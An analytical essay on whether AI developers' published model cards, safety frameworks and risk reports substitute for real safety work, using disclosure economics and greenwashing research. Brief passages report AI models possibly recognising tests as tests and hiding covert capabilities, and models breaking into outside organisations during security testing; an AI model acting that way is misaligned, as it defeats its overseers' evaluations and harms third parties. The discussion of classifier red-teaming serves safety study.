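# Can published model cards and safety frameworks substitute for actual safety practice?

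## What the documents are, and three ways they could replace safety work

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the models' dangers and how they guard against them. These documents range from a page or two to nearly two hundred pages. They contain test results, descriptions of safeguards, and promises about what the company will do if, for instance, a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon. Customers, journalists and governments rely on them because outsiders can rarely watch the testing.

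The safety work itself consists of testing a model before release, blocking dangerous requests, guarding the files that hold the trained model (its weights) against theft, and sometimes holding a model back. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Critics suspect that the documents can take the place of such work, much as a sustainability report can take the place of cutting pollution. Defenders reply that having to write down its safety work leads a company to do more of it.

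### Four kinds of document

The model card is the oldest and shortest of these documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany a trained model, and gave two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. A card lists the maker, version and licence, the intended uses, and the uses the maker advises against. For example, a text model's card might warn about passages shorter than 100 tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The card also gives test results by group, such as age, sex and skin type, so that readers can see where a good average hides poor results for some people. Under the proposal, a company need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and it can give minimal information about its training data if it cannot describe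 the data in full.

A system card is longer and accompanies the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 begins with the training data, the paid crowd workers and the testing by outside parties. It then covers dangerous capabilities, with separate findings on the risk from models acting autonomously and on chemical and biological weapons, and explains what each group of tests measured.

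A safety framework is a standing policy and does not belong to any one model. The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, is a table with three columns. On the left stand the capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. There are four:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
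- models that can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon;
- models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage;
- models that automate research, for example by replacing Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost.

The middle column lists Anthropic's own plans and the right-hand column lists its recommendations for the industry, and the two differ a good deal. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with the model or with stolen weights. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish what it finds. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the right-hand column unilaterally, so the table as a whole is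 not a promise.

Risk reports are the newest kind of document. Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report has to cover the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. It also has to record where practice departed from the previous report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter then lists weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

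The documents appeared in roughly that order. Mitchell and colleagues presented the model card at a conference in January 2019, with face recognition and toxicity filters in mind, not weapons. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September, according to its *voluntary commitments* (2026) page, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere have since required some publication. Risk reports began with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). Anthropic showed the unredacted version to an internal review team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It published the first risk report under its framework in February 2026.

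### Where substitution could happen

A document could replace safety work inside the company, in its readers' judgement, or in the law. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Inside the company, the claim is that people spend effort on writing that could go to testing models or building safeguards. Anthropic's subject-matter experts draft each risk report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, puts the August documents at 186 pages. Producing them takes real time, but some of the writing requires safety work, since nobody can honestly report a test that nobody ran. The report would replace safety work only if it crowded out tests or safeguards, and the page count doesn't show whether it did.

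Readers can also give a document the credit that belongs to the safety work. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model. A card doesn't change the model, so this effect comes from users responding to the text. They may have good reasons, because a card also explains what the model is for, and some readers, including me, find a model without instructions unappealing.

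Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be worth much, but Anthropic's August report moderately improved his view of the company. He presumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. A reader who forgets that presumption gives Anthropic credit for work that nobody outside the company has seen.

In law, the worry is that a government accepts a document when it might otherwise have made a rule. Clear cases are hard to find, and the closest is from 2023, when leading developers promised the White House that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. No federal statute governed the matter at the time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the executive order that followed, which required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results.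 So the promises did not stop the government from acting, although the order largely imposed a duty to report, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. We don't know whether the government would have written a stricter rule without the promises.

A more recent charge comes from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Anthropic does handle statutory requirements such as California's in separate documents. If Calvin is right about the contents, the state has a document on file when it could have had a binding rule on internal use.

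### Greenwashing and its AI counterpart

This kind of suspicion is much older in environmental affairs, where making environmental performance look better than it is is known as greenwashing. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which in 1985 began running advertisements with hibernating bears and free-swimming turtles. Chevron's environmental reputation improved relative to its rivals' in the areas where the advertisements ran. Early American critics used the word for any show of environmental concern that served as cover, but economists later narrowed it. Lyon and Maxwell, whose definition Bowen calls the most careful, limit it to selective disclosure, in which a company creates too good an impression by publishing true, favourable facts without fully disclosing the unfavourable ones. This narrower definition is easier to model and test, but Bowen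 points out that it misses a good deal, because companies can also make a show of environmental concern through their actions.

In 2022 and 2023, writers on internet forums devoted to AI risk adapted the idea as "safety-washing". They warned that a company might choose whichever definition of safety suited it, or use the word to mean a chatbot's politeness when its audience took it to mean preventing catastrophe. It might also hire a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it no power. The posts offered little evidence of how common any of this was, but their argument about incentives is still useful. A company that already has the public's approval has less reason to pay for the work that would earn it.

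A company can substitute documents for safety work without realising it, although both words suggest that it knows. It can believe every line of its own policy and still fall short in two ways. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), a review of research on organisations, separate the policy-practice gap, where an organisation does not carry out its stated policy, from the means-ends gap, where it carries out the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They consider the means-ends gap more common and more consequential in contemporary organisations. They say its results include increasingly complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources drifting away from the organisation's core goals.

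Anthropic's August report describes a gap between the company's policy and its practice. From May 2025 the company released models with classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models to help train them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February, with the gap still open, the company had rated the risk from its models "very low", and anyone who accepted that rating was relying on filters that were not running on this traffic. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to "low".

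The means-ends gap is harder to spot because the company does what its document says. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of how far its models can speed up AI research have saturated, so the scores no longer register gains in capability. A company in that position can run every test it promised and still not learn how much more capable its newest model is. Its reasoning can fail in a similar way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, though that conclusion does not mean the risk was high. Some tests also did damage: KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations during security testing in 2026.

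### The case that publishing produces work

Kolt and colleagues argue the opposite. They say that once developers report their test results and safeguards, outside experts can check the claims, careless companies come under pressure to spend more on safety, developers can learn from each other's failures, and governments find out where rules are needed. They give reasons for their proposal but do not measure whether any developer changed its behaviour. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which is itself a developer.

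Anthropic says that safety projects slip because they need cooperation from several parts of a company and often conflict with its commercial priorities. A public goal with a deadline makes delay embarrassing. The company calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) page records completion on 6 October 2026. This is the kind of sequence the argument predicts, although Anthropic set the goal, judged the result and announced it, and might have built the system anyway.

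Publication can also expose missing safety work, including the publisher's own. The public knows about the unfiltered contractor traffic because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report. But the February report was falsely reassuring about the same traffic, so the episode also supports the view that published documents can mislead readers.

### What would count as evidence

If two developers publish similar frameworks, but one filters all its traffic and the other leaves large parts unfiltered, then the text is a poor guide to conduct, and readers who trust both companies equally are giving the second too much credit. That comparison would not show that writing the framework caused the neglect. Better evidence would be a company that disclosed more and then did less safety work. Even then, the order of events can mislead, since a company may write more because its models have become more dangerous,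 or cut its safety staff for reasons unrelated to any report. A law that forces many companies to publish on the same date makes a better test, because the companies did not choose the timing. Evidence that the documents had replaced regulation would be legislators dropping or softening a rule because the documents existed.

If publishing these documents instead encourages safety work, we would expect companies to do more of it after publication, especially those that had been doing little, and to close gaps sooner once outsiders can read about them. Publication may also have no effect in either direction.

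All of these tests need a measure of safety work that is independent of the documents, and few such measures exist for AI developers. The public learned of the training delay of November 2026 from the chief executive's own essay, and of the contractor gap from the company's own report. Environmental researchers are better placed because they can compare what a company writes about its pollution with emissions and violations that others have recorded.

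## Theory: when it pays to publish instead of act

In the early 1980s economists found that, under certain conditions, a seller who knows more than the buyer can't gain by keeping quiet, because buyers will assume the worst. AI developers meet only some of those conditions. Where a condition isn't met, a developer may gain by publishing only its good results, or by publishing a promise to do safety work and then not doing it.

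### Why buyers should take silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the result with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can stay silent, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if he had seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So he does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the best boxes speak up to avoid getting only an average price, which gives those with the next best boxes the same reason to speak, and so on until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking.

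Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The salesman can always show everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves buyers with a lower opinion than the full data would. Buyers therefore never underrate a product. Rational buyers are also right on average, so they can't overrate some products without underrating others. They must then rate every product correctly, so the salesman has hidden nothing that would change their rating.

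This is the ideal case for those who defend publication. Readers would spot missing safety work from the gap in the document, and a law that made developers publish would add nothing to a law against lying. The result depends on five assumptions:

- The seller cannot make false statements, because a law or a warranty would punish him.
- Anyone can check a statement at no cost. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Industry-leading safeguards" has the same defect.
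- Telling costs nothing. Grossman's doctor would have to put his patient through medical school to explain his research on ulcers. An AI developer has a further difficulty, since full details of a weapons test might help someone to build the weapon.
- Buyers know what the seller knows.
- Buyers take in everything and assume the worst about whatever is missing.

Milgrom relaxes the last of these. If a buyer can absorb only a certain number of items of data, the salesman reports that many, choosing the most favourable. A sceptical buyer then assumes that the remaining items are no better than the worst of those he has heard. Suppose a developer has twelve test results and its readers will remember three. It features the best three, and a careless reader assumes that the other nine are similar. Few people will absorb all of Anthropic's August risk documents, so the summary's contents matter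 a good deal.

The assumption about what the seller knows is even more fragile. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Later work built on one of his answers, that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer can gain from this ignorance. Suppose a model is as likely to pass a safety test as to fail it, and readers value a model that passes at 100 and one that fails at 0. If readers know that a silent developer ran the test, they value its model at 0. If they think there is only an even chance that it ran the test, then two-thirds of silent developers never tested and one-third failed, so readers value a silent developer's model at 33. A developer whose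 model failed therefore gains 33 points by keeping quiet. If the chance of testing is 90 per cent, it gains only 9. Requiring developers to run the test, even if they didn't have to publish the result, would make their silence much easier to interpret.

### A break-even example

Grossman's seller can't add apples to the box, but an AI developer can choose how much safety work to do, so it has to decide whether to do what its document describes. The numbers in the following example are again illustrative, not estimates.

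Suppose an audience rewards a safety document with R = 100, in the form of business, trust or a regulator's patience. Writing the document costs 2, and the practice it describes costs c = 30. If the developer publishes without doing the work, outsiders expose this with probability q, and the developer then loses P = 60. A developer that publishes and acts nets 100 − 2 − 30 = 68, while one that publishes without acting nets 98 − 60q on average. Publishing without acting therefore yields more whenever qP < c, which here means q < 0.5.

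| Situation | c | P | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Cheap work, such as a filter the developer has already built | 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Costly work, such as holding back a finished model | 54 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Customers who have nowhere else to go | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| A law with heavy fines | 30 | 300 | 0.10 |

The cost c varies by safeguard, so the same developer may run the filters it describes but not carry out the pauses. Competition raises c, because a developer that delays can lose customers to a rival. Anthropic's six-week delay in training was presumably expensive for this reason. But some safety work pays for itself, since customers don't want a model that breaks into other companies' systems, and any such benefit should be subtracted from c before the comparison.

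The penalty for exposure, P, is small if every rival has had a similar embarrassment, and larger if customers can leave or a court can impose a fine. If the cost of the safety work, c, rises above 98, doing the work loses money whatever the audience thinks, so the developer must choose between publishing a document with no work behind it and publishing nothing. With P at 60, publishing the document is better even if exposure is certain, because the developer keeps 98 and loses only 60. A penalty of that size won't deter a developer from promising a pause it doesn't intend to make.

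The reward R doesn't appear in the condition because honest and hollow documents earn the same reward until someone tells them apart. If exposure also removed the reward, the total loss would be 160 and the break-even chance would fall to 0.19. Enthusiastic readers therefore do less harm if they are willing to withdraw the reward.

The same arithmetic supports the argument that publishing leads developers to do safety work. A precise public claim makes exposure more likely. If Anthropic had missed the date it set for its weapons-classifier goal, anyone could have noticed. A promise to "keep investing in safety" has no such date, so q is close to zero. But the developer chooses the wording, and a developer that means to skip the work has a strong incentive to be vague. The example also leaves out employees who would refuse to sign a false report, and they may matter more than any fine in a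 company full of people who worry about AI.

### Reporting the good half

A developer doesn't need to make a false claim to mislead its readers. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, cite a cruise line, Royal Caribbean, that pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the system on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law was strictest. Their model describes a company that behaves in this way while investors and activists try to see through it. The moves are as follows:

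1. The company has two activities. Each succeeds with probability r, and is then worth u to the company, or fails, and is then worth a smaller amount d.
2. The manager learns the result of each activity with probability θ (theta).
3. He reports both results, one or neither. Whatever he reports must be true.
4. If he reports a success and leaves out the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α (alpha) the activist finds any failure he has hidden and runs a campaign that costs the company P.
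5. Investors, who understand the manager's motives, set the share price. Later all the results come out.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes companies for hypocrisy but not for pollution itself, so a company that reports nothing is safe. They based this on real events. At the Johannesburg Earth Summit in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, while Exxon, which had spent years casting doubt on climate change, attracted less attention.

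The manager faces a difficult choice only when he knows of one success and one failure. If there is no penalty, he always reports the success alone. This partial-disclosure equilibrium holds even though investors are fully rational. They mark the company down somewhat for what it may be hiding, but they can't distinguish its manager from an honest one who has learned only one result.

This example shows the effect of a penalty on a company with a poor reputation (r = 0.3) and one that investors think well of (r = 0.8), with u at 100, d at 0 and θ at one half. The figures come from the model's formulas and show what investors would pay, before any penalty, if they expected managers to hide failures.

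| Manager's report | Poor reputation | Good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | 100 | 100 |
| Success only | 118 | 167 |
| Nothing | 35 | 133 |

Both managers report only the success. If the expected penalty, α times P, is 60, doing so is worth 58 to the company with the poor reputation and 107 to the one with the good reputation. The first manager then switches to full disclosure. The second does better by saying nothing, because investors who expect success assume he is silent because he doesn't know the results. His silence is worth 133, or 127 once investors realize what he is doing, and is his best choice in either case. The penalty stops the greenwashing at both companies, but the public no longer learns of the second company's success and still doesn't learn of its failure.

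Lyon and Maxwell say such companies "clam up". If the penalty is high enough to stop all selective reporting, companies stay silent when their chance of success, r, is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the share of their results that managers learn. When managers learn half of their results, companies with a chance of success above two-thirds stay silent. When managers learn nine-tenths, only those above about 0.91 do, because outsiders no longer take silence to mean that the manager doesn't know. Lyon and Maxwell therefore want governments to encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures by which a company measures its own effects, but they point out that managers have a reason to avoid them. Delmas, whom they cite, found in 2000 that many American firms declined to adopt one such standard because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An AI developer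 that avoids tests that might give worrying results benefits in the same way, because it has no bad results to disclose.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Lyon and Maxwell read this as the effect of closer scrutiny on companies with a lot of environmental risk. That fits the model, though Exxon at least also had a spill to explain. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, Lyon once expected greenwashing to decline, but by 2023 he saw an explosion of it.

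In the model, the company's chance of success is fixed, and the manager can't raise it by spending money. That is an important gap for the question of substitution, and Lyon and Maxwell left it to later research. Their result explains why a true report can make a company look better than it is, and why a company might stop reporting, but a developer that stops reporting may be doing exactly as much safety work as before.

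### Speaking to two audiences

Much of what AI developers publish consists of assurances and intentions that nobody can verify at the time of publication. Economists call such statements cheap talk if they are also free to make and not binding. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) find that whether an audience should believe cheap talk can depend on who else is listening.

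Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is powerful or modest, and both investors and a regulator want to know. Each figure in the table below is the developer's gain from having an audience believe the truth instead of the opposite. The numbers are invented, and the two-by-two form is Farrell and Gibbons's.

| True state | Investors | Regulator | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is powerful | +6 | −4 | +2 |
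| Model is modest | +3 | +5 | +8 |

When the developer speaks privately to investors, it does best to be honest in both states, perhaps because they will punish overselling later. It would privately tell the regulator that any model is modest, so the regulator should ignore what it says. If it has to make one public statement to both, its gains from the two audiences add up, and honesty is its best choice in either state. The regulator then learns the truth because investors hear the same statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

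Now suppose the regulator would impose much tighter rules on a powerful model, so that −4 becomes −8. The public total for a powerful model drops to −2, so the developer would call it modest, and neither investors nor the regulator can believe the developer's public claim. Investors could have learned the truth in private, but the regulator's presence makes the message unreliable, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

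Two audiences can also keep a speaker honest when neither could do so alone. Farrell and Gibbons's example is a firm that wants its bond-rating agency to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. In private it would lie to each, but in public the two incentives to lie conflict and may cancel out. AI developers face a similar conflict, since claiming that a model is very powerful attracts investment but alarms governments. This keeps a developer honest only if both audiences hear the same statement. A developer can avoid it by describing its model one way in a technical document and another way in a sales pitch, unless somebody reads both.

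Sometimes the speaker prefers to stay vague. In another of their examples, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay as long as they still hope to get it, so the boss keeps both by telling them nothing, even if they would believe a public announcement. A safety framework with a loosely worded threshold can work the same way. Safety-minded staff may expect the company to halt at that point, while investors expect it to continue.

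Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. This result depends on there being only two possible states of the world. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) allowed three and found cases where information flows in private but no public statement is credible. There is some laboratory evidence that people respond to a second audience. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that adding one changed communication between the sender and the original receiver. Lyon's research on real companies points the same way. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, he says that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely", and that those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were among the more likely to greenwash.

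### Keeping the display apart from the work

These models all assume a manager who calculates, but sociologists have an older explanation that doesn't. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) traces it to a 1977 article by Meyer and Rowan. In their account, organisations need legitimacy and get it by having the policies and departments that outsiders expect. Since conforming brings advantages whether or not it helps with the work, an organisation may come to manage its outward structure separately from its daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of a sustainability department with too few staff and little influence over the rest of the organisation.

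A safety team could end up in the same position without anyone planning it. A company might hire people to write its framework because governments and peers expect one, while its engineers keep working to their own deadlines.

In the break-even example, closer checking (a higher q) makes the company do what it wrote, but the company may have written down the wrong practices. This is the means-ends gap. Lyon and Montgomery discuss Wijen's argument that it is a particular danger in opaque fields, where cause and effect are hard to trace. Outsiders who enforce specific practices there can make matters worse, because companies then put their effort into complying with practices that don't solve the problem. AI safety is surely an opaque field. If a regulator insists on a saturated test, the developer will run it and have less time to devise a better one.

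### Predictions that evidence can test

If unravelling works, a law that forces every company to publish should cause little surprise, because readers will already have lowered their opinion of companies that stayed silent. If the law brings out a good deal of unexpected bad news, readers had been judging those companies too generously.

The break-even condition implies that developers will make hollow claims where the work is expensive and outsiders can't see it. We would therefore expect them to keep promises about cheap filters more often than promises about expensive security or pauses. When someone starts checking, we would expect conduct to improve in the areas they check, and perhaps nowhere else.

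Lyon and Maxwell's model implies no simple relation between how much a company discloses and how well it performs. Cleaner companies have more good news to report, but they are also more likely to keep quiet when their record is mixed. A new penalty for selective reporting should lead companies with poor reputations to disclose more, and well-regarded companies that know little about their own effects to disclose less. The two-audience model is a reason to compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells regulators, especially about how powerful its AI models are.

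If decoupling is the better explanation, companies with very different safeguards should publish much the same text and adopt it when their peers do. This pattern would be weak evidence by itself, since a company may copy a rival's policy because the policy is good. The evidence would be stronger if the people who wrote the text had no say over releases.

If publishing a safety commitment leads a company to do more safety work, precise, dated promises should lead to more of it than vague ones. Testing this requires knowing how much of the work was done before the promise, because a company that promises what it has nearly finished will appear to keep its word even if the promise had no effect.

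## Observational studies: sustainability reports compared with environmental records

In the United States, many factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and electric utilities file certified figures on the fuel they burn. Researchers can compare these records with companies' sustainability reports. Such comparisons show that some companies' reports mislead readers, and that readers sometimes reward the companies anyway. They provide much less evidence on whether writing a report leads a company to do less about its pollution.

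### Whether dirtier companies disclose more

Economists who believe in unravelling expect clean companies to disclose more, because they have more good news to report. Many sociologists instead expect companies to write more about the environment when pollution has damaged their reputation, because they want to repair that reputation.

Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared the environmental passages in the annual reports of 131 American companies with their toxic releases, adjusted for company size. Companies that released more also wrote more about the environment, as the sociologists expect. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), however, in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 companies from the five most polluting American industries and found that the cleaner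 ones disclosed more.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Companies have to mention lawsuits and clean-up costs in their annual reports to shareholders if these are large enough to affect their finances. Companies that pollute more have more of both, so the amount of environmental text in an annual report partly reflects how much the company pollutes. Clarkson and colleagues scored only voluntary disclosures, which they took from companies' environmental and social responsibility reports. Their index is based on the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, a widely used standard for such reports. It gives most of its points for figures and other details that a poor performer can't easily imitate, and few for statements of commitment.

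Suppose a polluting paper company has forty lines in its annual report about a lawsuit over a contaminated river, while a clean rival has five lines about recycling. In their sustainability reports, the clean company gives ten years of emissions figures and the polluting one prints a letter from its chief executive about stewardship. A researcher who counts lines in the annual reports will conclude that the polluting company discloses more, and one who awards points for figures in the sustainability reports will conclude that the clean company does, even if neither makes a counting error.

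The choice of companies matters too. Patten's sample included companies outside the most polluting industries, and in a mixed sample a chemical company will probably both pollute more and face more questions about pollution than a food company. Patten controlled for industry only by separating environmentally sensitive industries from the rest. Clarkson and colleagues sampled only heavily polluting industries, so they were mostly comparing companies that all faced some pressure to explain their pollution.

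Clarkson and colleagues found that clean companies gave more evidence, but they didn't think this refuted the sociologists. They also found that companies whose environmental legitimacy was under threat made more of the soft claims that outsiders can't readily check, a pattern they called "legitimization".

Even within one industry, the results conflict. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) examined 15 chemical companies and found that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and worse compliance records. The sample is small, however, and the pattern may arise because companies with serious pollution problems need larger environmental departments.

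A critical review with almost the same title as Patten's paper, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, looks for the source of the contradictions in how researchers measure performance. Companies can rank differently depending on whether researchers use total releases, releases per dollar of sales, releases weighted by toxicity, or fines. For example, a company that releases a thousand tonnes of a mild irritant ranks worse by weight than one that releases ten tonnes of arsenic, but better when releases are weighted by toxicity.

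Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied which environmental information companies on the two main American stock exchanges disclose. Their results support the idea that poor performers withhold financially important information that might worry investors and publish more of what won't. Such a company can produce a long report that reveals little of importance, so a report's length is weak evidence of either good or bad performance.

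### The credit that readers give

Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten (2012), in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, asked whether companies' environmental reputations depend on what they do or what they disclose. They examined 92 American companies in environmentally sensitive industries. Companies with worse environmental performance tended to have better reputations and were more likely to belong to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that assessors rate as leaders in sustainability. Voluntary disclosure helped explain both results. Index members also tended to have better reputations, so disclosure could help a company's reputation both directly and by helping it join the index.

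This is fairly direct evidence that readers give companies credit for what they publish when that credit should depend on what they do. The result is less surprising given that the index's assessors relied heavily on a questionnaire that companies filled in themselves. But the study compared companies at a single time, so it can't establish that disclosure came before reputation. Large, famous companies may pollute more, publish more and have better reputations for largely unrelated reasons.

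Investors may also value climate initiatives regardless of their results. Consky's *Corporate 'greenwashing' can satisfy stakeholders without environmental results, study finds* describes a study in the *British Journal of Management* of 592 companies in 35 countries from 2002 to 2019. Companies with more climate initiatives had higher market values, and poor results from those initiatives didn't reduce the values. Emissions rose along with the number of initiatives, and companies whose boards had a sustainability committee also emitted more.

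The researchers suspect greenwashing, but company growth could explain some of the findings. A growing company usually emits more, faces more questions about the climate and is worth more to investors, and it may set up a committee because its emissions are rising. Growth less easily explains why poor results brought no penalty. That finding is consistent with investors rewarding the initiative itself, but also with investors not caring about emissions at all.

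### What companies leave out

In *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, Boiral (2013) compared 23 reports by energy and mining companies with news from outside the companies. All the reports had the top grades, A or A+, under the Global Reporting Initiative's system. Boiral found 116 significant events in which the companies bore some responsibility for environmental or social harm. The companies had left 90 per cent of these events out of their reports, which totalled about 2,700 pages. The reports also contained 1,258 pictures, which Boiral considered clearly disconnected from the effects of the companies' business.

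An A grade meant that the company had addressed the full list of indicators, and a plus sign meant that someone outside the company had checked the report. Neither measured how the company had behaved, so treating an A+ as a sign of good environmental performance was the same mistake as treating a thorough system card as proof that a model is safe.

Boiral looked for specific events in the reports, so his method catches omissions that a comparison of scores would miss. Its main limitation is that it has no comparison group. Companies with lower grades, or with no report, might have disclosed even fewer of their accidents. Journalists also choose which events to cover, and a spill near a city will probably get more attention than one in a remote mining district. The study is strong evidence that highly graded reports can be badly incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the companies would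 have had fewer accidents if they had spent less time on their reports.

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, looked at omissions on a far larger scale, in 4,750 companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the cost of the environmental damage companies do. They calculated a score for each company as follows:

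1. List the environmental indicators that are relevant to the company's industries, and find the share for which it publishes worldwide figures.
2. Estimate how much of the company's total environmental damage comes from the indicators it publishes.
3. Subtract the share of damage from the share of indicators.

A draft of Marquis and Toffel's paper gives the example of a railway with 27 relevant pollutants. The railway publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 per cent, which makes it look very open. But those 22 account for only 51 per cent of the damage, so the railway scores 0.30, the difference between the two shares.

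More environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively. In the draft, companies whose environmental performance was worse by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies vary) scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny by activists and journalists, who watch dirty companies more closely and so make it riskier for them to leave out their worst figures. The number of environmental groups in a company's home country and the level of civil liberties there made no difference on average, but both strengthened the tendency of dirtier companies to publish the figures that mattered.

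The result fits one part of Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which the threat of punishment pushes companies with poor reputations towards full disclosure. The model also predicts that some well-regarded companies will stop disclosing. The score is poorly suited to detecting this, because companies that publish nothing and companies that publish everything both get a zero. When Marquis and Toffel left out the companies that published nothing, they got nearly the same results.

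In the draft, companies listed only at home averaged −0.051, and those also listed on a foreign stock exchange averaged −0.106. The draft presents this as a difference in the amount of greenwashing, but both numbers are below zero, so on average both groups published a larger share of their damage than of their indicators. A company can still score below zero while withholding a lot. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions will score well below zero, because those gases do most of its damage, even if it discloses nothing about its other releases. The study explains why some companies disclose more selectively than others, but it doesn't show that most companies were greenwashing.

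The measure of damage is also a problem. Trucost estimated it by applying typical pollution rates to a company's revenue from each industry. A company that had cleaned up its factories could look much like a competitor that hadn't, so a "worse performer" here is largely a company in a dirtier business. The disclosure score also relies partly on the same damage model, so the disclosure and damage measures aren't independent.

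### A registry with very few rules

The American voluntary greenhouse gas registry allowed a closer comparison, because researchers could check the emissions cuts each company claimed against cuts calculated from the fuel it used. Congress provided for the registry in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the Department of Energy ran it from 1994 until its suspension in 2011. Companies that joined reported their emissions cuts publicly.

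The department kept the rules loose to encourage companies to join. A company could report on its whole business or on a single project. It could measure reductions against its past emissions or against an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. It could report a fall in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output.

This allowed companies to mislead without lying. Suppose a utility upgrades an old power station and cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year, then opens a coal plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year. It can truthfully report a reduction of 100,000 tonnes from the upgrade, although its total emissions have risen by 400,000. AI developers have similar freedom when they write their own capability thresholds and choose the tests for them.

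Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electric utilities that joined the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry with those that stayed out. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. The utilities that stayed out cut their emissions.

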